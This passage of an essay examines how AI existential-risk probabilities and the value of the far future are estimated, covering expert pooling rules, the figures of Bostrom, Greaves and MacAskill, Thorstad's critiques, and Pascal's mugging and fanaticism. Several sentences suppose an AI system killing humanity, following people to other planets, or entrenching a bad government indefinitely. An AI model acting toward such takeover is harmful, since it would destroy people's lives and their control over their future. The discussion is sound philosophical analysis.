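| Everything relevant | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3% | 32% |
| 30% reliable | 7.8% | 58% | 7.6% | 59% |
| Nothing against catastrophe | 32% | 100% | 32% | 100% |

The two rules differ most when the experts are confident and contradict each other, which is common in arguments about AI. Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming, and admits that some cases are paradoxical. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about and so gives the tumour a probability of 100%. Yager's rule would count the disagreement as ignorance and leave the diagnosis almost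 entirely open.

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Dempster's rule could turn 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it counts each expert as a separate reason to expect no catastrophe. If ten experts each said 20% and assigned nothing to ignorance, it would combine their estimates into about one in a million. That would be absurd if they had all read the same papers, as AI experts often have. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a form of geometric averaging. It would combine 15% and 20% into about 17%, and leave the ten experts at 20%.

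### Whether the extra numbers help

Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable", so policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of p(doom). An expert who can't justify 10% may be no better at justifying 1%, 9% and 90%. Analysts have also had more practice giving probabilities, and learning from the results, than giving belief and plausibility. But Lohn suggests that people may find it easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true.

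Another weakness of plausibility as a guide to policy is that ignorance alone can make it high. A person who knows nothing about a claim must give both the claim and its denial a plausibility of 100%. Lohn expects that the great ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high plausibilities, which could lead governments to act more aggressively. But a high plausibility for extinction may only mean that nobody has found much evidence against it, and the plausibility of AI ending all disease could be high for the same reason.

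A simpler option is to keep the probability and label the evidence behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Wilson and colleagues report some agreement among risk researchers that people find this more informative and trustworthy than other ways of expressing uncertainty about a probability. But the label doesn't show which side the evidence favours. Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers could be useful even if nobody combined them with a formula. If the sceptics and the worried group had answered these questions, readers could have checked whether the two groups really agreed on how little evidence there is for catastrophe.

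## How the value of the far future is calculated

When Gowers calculated the value of a small cut in extinction risk, he counted only the 8.2 billion people now alive. Other writers add everyone who might live later, and their estimates of that number range from about 30 billion to 10⁵⁸. The highest estimate is more than 10⁴⁷ times the lowest, whereas LeCun's and Yampolskiy's probabilities of doom differ by a factor of roughly 10,000.

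### From one planet to 10⁵⁸ lives

The smallest of Nick Bostrom's best-known estimates of future lives includes only people on Earth. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. That gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each.

His larger figures depend on the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered only the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He put the number of stars there at 10¹³ and supposed that computers powered by each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second, so:

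10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ per mind = 10³⁸ minds at a time

If a simulated life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer a second. Bostrom also gives a version without digital minds, in which 10¹⁰ biological people live around each star and the loss is over 10¹³ lives a second.

These are rates of loss, so a total also depends on how many stars are within reach and how long people could use them. The 2013 paper gives a total of 10⁵² lives, mostly digital. The 2003 assumptions give the same number if 10²⁰ stars are within reach and each powers its computers for a billion years, since 10⁴⁵ minds at a time for 10⁷ centuries makes 10⁵² lives of a century each.

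In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reaches 10⁵⁸. Space probes travelling at between 50% and 99% of the speed of light could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest away, a range that Pablo (2022) also gives in a summary of Bostrom's later work. Machines would surround each star, capture most of its energy and use it for computing:

10²⁰ stars × 10⁴⁷ operations per second × 10¹⁸ seconds = 10⁸⁵ operations

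10⁸⁵ operations ÷ 10²⁷ operations per life = 10⁵⁸ lives

The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8* give the same two totals. In this calculation, each star supports 100,000 times as much computing as in *Astronomical Waste*, because Bostrom chose a different hypothetical machine. If a tenth of the stars had a habitable planet, and a billion biological people lived on each planet for a billion years, the total would be about 10³⁵.

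Bostrom calls 10⁵⁸ a lower bound, since more efficient computers might support more minds. The bound applies to how many minds physics allows if the technology works and no alien civilisation has taken the stars first. The number of people who will actually exist could be smaller.

The sums also assume that digital minds would be conscious and have lives worth living, and that creating a happy person is as good as saving one. Bostrom argues that the conclusion survives some weakening of these assumptions, including some discounting of future goods. But it survives discounting only if the rate is extremely low or falls over time. At a constant 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now would count for less than 1/10⁴³ as much as a life today.

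Some people think that extinction is bad only for those who die in it. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that about six billion people would each lose an average of 40 years of life. He thought this loss comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. He added that some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the cosmic endowment, which would raise the stakes again. People who hold this view would then have a reason to hurry, so that the technology arrived before they died.

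Someone who counts all future lives equally has much less reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years (10 million is 1% of a billion).

### Bostrom's sum

The 2013 paper uses the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁶ lives to value a cut in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the two gives a hundred million lives.

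Bostrom then repeats the exercise with 10⁵² lives. To allow for doubt, he gives that figure only a 1% chance of being right, and he shrinks the cut in risk to one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

But the paper says the cut would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives, which is ten billion times too low.

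Bostrom's figure of 10²⁰ lives is already about 12 billion times the present population, so correcting the slip only strengthens his conclusion. The conclusion would also survive a much larger error in the other direction, because the cut would still be worth ten billion lives if the correct answer of 10³⁰ were too high by a factor of 10²⁰.

Defenders can fairly call this robustness, since nobody has to trust the exact inputs. But it also means readers can't use the answer to catch a mistake. By contrast, an error of a factor of ten billion would have changed Gowers's eight million lives to either less than a thousandth of a life or ten million times the world's population, and anyone would have noticed.

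The input that matters most is the 10⁻²⁰. Nobody could tell an action that lowers the risk by that much from one that raises it by the same amount, and in the second case the answer is minus 10³⁰ lives. (Whether people should follow expected value at such odds, even with the right inputs, is a separate question.)

### Greaves and MacAskill's price of a life

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use less extreme probabilities. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), they argue that the most important decisions today matter mainly for their effects on the far future. For AI, they start from two deliberately cautious estimates: at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in the next century, and at least a 1% chance that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Multiplying these gives a reduction in risk of 0.001%, which the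 Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes as a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

If every dollar lowers the risk by the same amount, $100 lowers it by 10⁻¹². The value of that reduction depends on how many future lives are at stake.

| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | a ten-billionth of a dollar |
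| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | a hundredth of a cent |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | $1 |

The restricted estimate assumes that ten billion people live on Earth for another million years. Even then, saving a life through AI safety would be 5,000 times cheaper than saving one with malaria nets. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that nets cost about $5,000 per life saved.

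The 0.1% is well below most published estimates of AI risk, so few people who worry about AI would object to it. The 1% is as hard to check as the reduction in risk that Gowers supposed. An earlier version of the paper assumed that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001%. The 2021 version gets the same figure by multiplying 0.1% by 1%, which makes it clearer what a reader has to believe but adds no evidence for it.

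Someone who accepts the 0.001% figure can think the money well spent without assuming a vast future. Among the 8.2 billion people alive now, $1 billion would save an expected 82,000 lives, at about $12,200 each. That is less than three times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives by averaging over many possible futures, and the futures with the most people account for most of the average. If humanity filled the Milky Way for 10¹¹ centuries, 10³⁶ people might live there, so even a one-in-a-million chance of that future would add 10³⁰ expected lives. They draw on Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), which puts the expected total at about 10³⁰, and at about 10²⁸ for someone extremely pessimistic about space settlement and digital minds.

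### When the danger never passes

These calculations multiply a reduction in today's risk by the value of the whole future, which assumes that humanity will be safe once it survives the present danger. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) asks what happens if the danger returns every century. He gives future people the same weight as present people and accepts expected value reasoning, so that his argument can persuade people who share those views.

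His starting point is a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, this is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is 999.

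Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and can't affect later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f*·*r*. Survival secures this century's value and the chance of later ones, which together are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. Therefore:

gain = *f*·*r* × *v*/*r* = *f*·*v*

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50*v*. Both gains equal 0.5*v*, or half a century of human life. A higher p(doom) makes a safety measure more likely to save the future, but it also makes that future shorter.

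If safety work reduces risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20%, but 0.5*v* when it is 0.2%.

Under this model, saving an expected life costs more than Greaves and MacAskill estimate. With ten billion lives per century and a constant 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by 0.001 percentage points saves 0.00001 × 5 × 10 billion, or 500,000, expected lives. If that cut costs $1 billion, each expected life costs $2,000 instead of $1. With a constant 1% risk, it would cost $100. Both figures are still below the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, but no longer by several orders of magnitude.

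Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are worth more than this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.1*v* in the simple model. The same cut would be worth 0.5*v* if successive centuries were worth *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, and 4.5*v* if they were worth *v*, 4*v*, 9*v* and so on. Growth like this produces enormous values only when the risk is very low. For example, if the risk is 0.02% a century and value grows with the square of time, the same proportional cut is worth five million *v*.

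Longer-lasting policies change the result less than one might expect. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth about 0.56*v*, and cutting it by nine-tenths 45*v*. Eliminating all risk forever would have infinite value in the model, but according to a later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*, nobody has proposed anything that could do it.

Defenders of astronomical values can reasonably reply that growth might come in a sudden leap. Suppose people or digital minds spread through the Solar System after five centuries, so that each later century held 10¹⁹ lives instead of 10¹⁰. Even with a permanent 20% risk per century, halving this century's risk would then be worth about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ lives, compared with five billion under the simple model's *f*·*v*. The same argument doesn't work for the Milky Way, because light takes about 1,000 centuries to cross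 it, and at a 20% risk per century humanity would have about a 1-in-10⁹⁷ chance of lasting that long.

### When the danger soon passes

Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils", after which a civilisation that had learned to control its technology would be relatively safe.

Suppose the risk is *r* this century and a much lower *s* in every later one. Survival is now worth *v* + *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, or *v*/*s*, so the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is:

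gain = *f*·*r*·*v*/*s*

If *r* is 20% and *s* is 0.01%, this equals 2,000·*f*·*v*, which is 2,000 times the gain when the risk stays constant. Under this formula, a higher risk today makes safety work more valuable, as most people would expect.

The gain shrinks if the dangerous period lasts longer, because people must then survive the rest of it before they are safe. The table shows the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in this century alone. The figures for periods of two centuries or more come from Thorstad.

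| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

The answer therefore depends heavily on *s*, which nobody can observe because the safe period hasn't begun. Even after it began, people would need about 30,000 centuries (three million years) without a catastrophe to be 95% confident from survival alone that the risk was below 0.01% per century.

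Averaging over possible values of *s* doesn't remove the problem. Someone who is 99% sure the risk will stay at 20%, and sees a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% next century, should value the cut at 0.99·*f*·*v* + 0.01 × 2,000·*f*·*v*, or about 21·*f*·*v*. About 95% of that value comes from the 1% possibility. If the risk might instead fall to one in a million, the same 1% chance would make the cut worth about 2,000·*f*·*v*. Defenders can fairly say that 99% confidence in permanent danger would be hard to justify. But nobody has evidence that could distinguish a future risk of 0.01% from a risk of one in a million, and the choice between them changes the value by a factor of 100.

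Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting the risk to fall, including Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser and perhaps more united. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would lead their governments to care about the safety of at most 20 times as many people. Thorstad thinks that is far too small a change to reduce the risk by the necessary amount.

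Space settlement would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, since a disaster on one planet would leave the others intact. But Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six overall, and at only one in 10,000 from all natural causes. Most of the other risk comes from human technology, and a hostile AI system might be able to follow people to other planets.

Thorstad considers an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner probably the best argument that the risk of catastrophe will fall. As people get richer, each extra purchase improves their lives less, while they have more to lose in a catastrophe. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety, and under some conditions this drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the greatest dangers come from new technology.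 Safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. This is a large gap when the risk comes from AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check that their goals hadn't changed. They might therefore enforce a set of laws indefinitely, including laws against dangerous technology. This is still a hypothesis, since nobody has built such systems, but if it is right, *s* could be extremely low and surviving the arrival of powerful AI would matter enormously.

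### Cumulative risk

A small change in the chance of lasting a billion years can require a very large change in the risk per century. In his Earth-only calculation, Bostrom values a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk as though it added a 10⁻⁸ chance of 10¹⁶ lives. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if the risk per century is *r*, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. That chance reaches 10⁻⁸ only if *r* is below about two in a million. Thorstad points out that this is about 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many people who work on existential risk give for this century.

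With a constant 20% risk per century, civilisation would last five centuries on average, and Bostrom's cut would be worth 10⁻⁸ × 5 × 1 billion, or 50, lives instead of a hundred million. His arithmetic is still right if later centuries will be safe once people get through the present danger. But the risk in each later century would have to be well below one in ten million, since otherwise few civilisations would last the full billion years.

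The next table shows how much a constant risk reduces several estimates of future lives. The first three columns of numbers are Greaves and MacAskill's, as reported by Thorstad, who calculated the others.

| Where people live | Lives per century | Centuries | Total without risk | Expected total at 20% risk | Expected total at 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
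| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ |

The expected totals for space are still enormous, partly because Thorstad generously assumes that people live there from the start.

Reducing one danger also achieves less if others remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its original level. In their most favourable model, each year of life saved cost between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad added a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. When he also assumed that the spending would lower the biological risk only in this century, it rose to between $250 and $1,000. GiveWell's best charities save a year of life for about $100. Work on AI safety would likewise achieve less if a world that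 survives AI remains exposed to engineered diseases and nuclear war.

Keeping risk low for millions of years would also require cooperation between generations that can never meet. If one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. People today can't reward or punish their distant descendants, so they have little power to make those descendants careful.

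### How many people there will be

Thorstad also objects that Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many people a place could hold and then assume that many will live there. Earth could already support more people than it does, but women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965. For decades, birth rates in most rich countries have been too low to keep the population steady. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline.

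Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world average settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing killed humanity off. At 1.8 children, the total would still be about 30 billion. With that total, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would save 300,000 future lives, at about $3,300 each.

Some people reply that groups with large families will make up a growing share of the population, or that technology will make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups with the most children, and that washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline. That is reasonable evidence about the next century. Extrapolating the trend to births over the next two thousand years is much more speculative, and Geruso and Spears's numbers alone aren't enough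 to justify it.

Even if people spread through space, the expected value of the future depends on how quickly they settle it. A model by Christian Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One provides 10,000 years of healthy life with certainty, and the other slightly raises the chance that humanity will survive the next thousand years and then expand at a tenth of the speed of light. The second has the higher expected value if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad then assumed that each colony would need a thousand years to fill up before sending settlers to the next star, five light-years away. Under that assumption, the second option has the higher expected value only if the risk is below about 0.145% per century. At Tarsney's threshold of 1.34%, the first option would be 500 times as valuable as the second.

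These corrections greatly change the estimate of the most likely future but have much less effect on the expected number of lives. Suppose someone is almost sure that only 30 billion more people will be born, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to the Solar System future in the table, with its constant 20% risk. That chance adds 4 × 10¹³ expected lives, more than 1,000 times the 30 billion. To avoid this result, a sceptic must give space settlement a far smaller probability or reject expected value in such cases.

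Digital minds make it even harder to rely on birth rates. Computers could copy them in large numbers, and Thorstad accepts that minds programmed to value expansion would be much more likely than people to fill the available space. He notes the uncomfortable consequence that someone who wanted as many good lives as possible might have to put the safety of digital populations ahead of human safety and welfare.

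### Better and worse ways to survive

All these sums give extinction a value of zero and assume that everyone who avoids it is heading for the same future. Bostrom's suggested rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the rule, using an example in which terrorists have weapons that create a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted.

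Let *P* be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid it. The effect of an action is:

change = (*P*_new − *P*_old) × *K*_old + *P*_new × (*K*_new − *K*_old)

If the original future has a value of 1, forming the government changes that value by 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05), or −0.04. Maxipok supports forming the government because it includes only the first term. With a gain of 0.01, the government is worth having only if it makes the future less than 1% worse.

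Maxipok would still work if possible futures were either almost worthless or almost ideal, and nobody could create anything in between. Bostrom suggested that many fairly good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator might never discover what is good, or might know and not care.

Another defence of Maxipok is that value has an upper limit, so that a happy world of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since a hell ten times as large is much worse. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and somebody could fill them with suffering. On this view, even a chance of slightly more than one in 10²² of that happening would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would give someone who adopted the upper limit to defend Maxipok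 a reason to want extinction.

The best uses of matter and energy may also be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, which would make any future without them nearly worthless by comparison. The Forethought paper leaves this open, but argues that different groups might divide up space. If one group used a third of the stars in the best way and the others wasted theirs, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

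Critics can still object that small improvements will fade over thousands of years, while extinction is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that some institutions may also become permanent, either because AI systems enforce them or because distant star systems are easy to defend. It considers such permanence at least as likely as extinction this century. The AI systems that could keep the risk of catastrophe permanently low could also keep a bad government in power indefinitely.

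The argument matters for p(doom) because an AI system that killed everyone might go on to settle the stars itself. Multiplying the probability of such a takeover by 10⁵⁸ lost lives assumes that whatever the AI created would be worth almost nothing. That may be right, but it is a moral judgement about unknown minds, and the number of stars is not evidence for it.

The paper proposes that people who care about the long term should work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including decisions about the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. Such decisions may well matter as much as preventing extinction. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the 5% loss in the paper's world government example is an invented number.

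## Tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous values

Bostrom multiplied a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in existential risk by 10⁵² possible lives, and the result was enormous even after he divided it by a hundred to allow for doubt. Someone could accept every number in that calculation and still refuse to act on the result. Philosophers often discuss that refusal through Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger uses the same kind of arithmetic to get a wallet.

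### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky asked how small the probability could be that the threat is true. People usually treat simpler claims as more likely, and 3^^^^3 takes only six characters to write. Adding another arrow would barely complicate the threat but would make it unimaginably worse. An AI system that judged probabilities by complexity and maximised expected value might therefore let such threats determine everything it did. Yudkowsky had no solution, but said he would sooner question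 his grasp of rationality than pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for a wallet containing ten livres, which Pascal values at one happy day of life. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, and he values every extra day equally:

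10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

He sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have replied that bigger promises deserve more suspicion. Earlier in the story, he gives a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay him 100 livres but a much lower chance for 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much. But to be safe from every offer, his probability would have to fall at least tenfold each time the mugger added a zero, however many he added. If it only halved each time, every extra zero would make the expected payoff five times as large.

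### Fanaticism in small steps

Pascal's way of deciding commits him to fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good, however small, is better than any sure good if the possible good is large enough. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives a more exact definition: for any probability ε above zero, and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that getting *V* with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain.

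Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit, since *V* only has to be larger than *v*/ε. Wilkinson wants to persuade people who reject expected value theory as well, so he starts with an argument that doesn't use it. Compare these options:

- saving one life for certain
- a 99.9999% chance of saving 10¹⁰ lives
- a 99.9999% × 99.9999% chance of saving 10^(10¹⁰) lives

Each option seems better than the one before, because it saves vastly more lives and reduces the chance of success by only one part in a million. After about 13.8 million such steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. If every step is an improvement, the last option is better than saving one life for certain, and further steps can make the chance arbitrarily small.

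The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The second is that a large enough gain can always make up for a slightly lower probability. Wilkinson admits that some people will find it easier to reject the second assumption than to accept fanaticism.

He also warns against trusting the intuition that fanaticism is absurd. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These studies are good evidence that people judge small probabilities badly. But people are no better at imagining 10^(10¹⁰) lives, so the feeling that each step is an improvement is also suspect.

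### Reckless, timid or intransitive

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove that everyone must accept at least one uncomfortable answer. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers a series of trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
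|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

A person who takes every trade will almost certainly die that night. Any theory of how to value risky options must therefore be *reckless*, *timid* or *intransitive*. On a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. On a timid theory, it is sometimes not worth accepting a slightly lower probability for a larger gain, however large the gain is. On an intransitive theory, every trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is no better than the first.

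Someone with intransitive preferences who also prefers the first ticket to the last can lose money without limit. The devil could lead them through the 50,000 trades, charge them a penny to swap the last ticket for the first, and start again.

Recklessness leads to trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A reckless person with two separate tickets would therefore swap whatever prize the first one won for the unplayed second ticket. This means they should think the second ticket is better from the start, even though both offer the same gamble.

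Reckless people also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that believes, correctly and with near certainty, that infinite value is impossible. It could build a utopia, but if its members were reckless they would probably spend nearly everything looking for a way to create infinite value. They would keep looking as long as they weren't completely certain of failure.

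Changing a bet gradually can make timidity look less sensible. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In an improved version, a winning draw saves 10,000, except that one winning draw in 100 saves only 999. Another improvement raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the unlucky one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and the unlucky draw saves nobody. For some numbers like these, a timid theory implies that the final raffle is no better than the original, even though every change seemed a clear improvement.

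Timid theories can also make today's choices depend on events that nobody can affect. If value has an upper limit and remote galaxies have already brought the universe close to it, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. This is hard to believe, but fanatics can't adopt a general rule that unaffected events never matter. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that this rule also conflicts with fanaticism, and that only a restricted version supports fanaticism.

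Being unsure which moral theory is right may not avoid this problem. Someone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and has even 1% credence in a theory with no upper limit on value, will follow that theory whenever its stakes are large enough, whatever the other theories recommend. Beckstead and Thomas treat this as a possible reason to handle moral uncertainty differently, for example by following only the theory that seems most likely.

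Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, responds to the paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it gives bad results. That is reasonable when dealing with the devil or a mugger. But someone deciding whether to fund AI safety needs to know whether decision theory still works for a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving 10²⁴ lives, and the paradox alone doesn't establish where it stops being reliable.

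### Upper limits, thresholds and risk aversion

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. If nothing could be worth more to Pascal than a trillion happy days, the expected value of the mugger's best offer would be 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹² happy days, or a ten-thousandth of a day, and Pascal would keep his wallet. But the limit has to be low enough, since a limit of 10⁵² lives would leave Bostrom's calculation unchanged.

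A low limit has strange effects even when no probability is small. Suppose ten billion (10¹⁰) happy years are close to the limit. Anna can toss a coin for 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, or for 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. She should choose the first, because the extra 70 orders of magnitude are worth less to her than one second of misery. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) also shows that people who add up everyone's welfare and then cap the total will sometimes choose options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

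Other philosophers, including Bradley Monton, would ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 because he took that to be a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, a risk most people ignore. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton thinks the threshold can vary from person to person, within reason.

The result then depends on how finely somebody divides the possible outcomes. A forum post, *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, gives an example from Kosonen's later work: an asteroid that causes extinction on 4 January 2055. That is far less likely than extinction by an asteroid at some time this century, so a person could ignore it. The same reasoning applies to AI. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the remaining 27,000 days, is 1 in 2.7 million for each day. That is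 below both thresholds, so somebody who considered each day separately would ignore the whole 1%.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking all the outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignoring only the two extreme ends, except to break ties. How people describe the outcomes no longer matters. Pascal would ignore the mugger's 10¹⁸ days, which are at the good end. But he might not be able to ignore extinction. Kosonen argues that some futures, such as ones full of suffering, are even worse than extinction and likely enough to keep it out of the bad end.

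The repaired rule still behaves oddly near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability slightly below it is no better than creating one life with a probability slightly above it. And a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough good would still beat any sure thing, although that chance is barely higher than one just below the threshold.

Small chances also add up over repeated decisions. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit a million times gives up a 63% chance of winning at least once. Pruss (2022) therefore proposes applying this kind of trimming to whole policies instead of single decisions. This deals with repeated offers, but people must then decide which choices belong to the same policy, a problem much like deciding how finely to divide outcomes.

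Monton argues that individuals live only once, so they can't count on rare successes to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, and the rare successes average out across all of them. Kosonen shows the limits of this reply with a story in which Satan offers to toss a biased coin every fifty years. Heads would create so many happy planets that accepting always has the higher expected value, but tails would torment everyone on Earth for fifty years. The chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is so small that if humanity keeps accepting, it will almost certainly suffer for a billion years and gain nothing.

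Risk aversion gives Pascal only limited protection against the mugger. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person gives less weight to the chance of a good outcome, for example by squaring it. Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ would then count as 10⁻³². He would refuse an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days, but the mugger could raise it to 10³⁴, making the deal worth 100 happy days again. To prevent this, Pascal would also need an upper limit on value.

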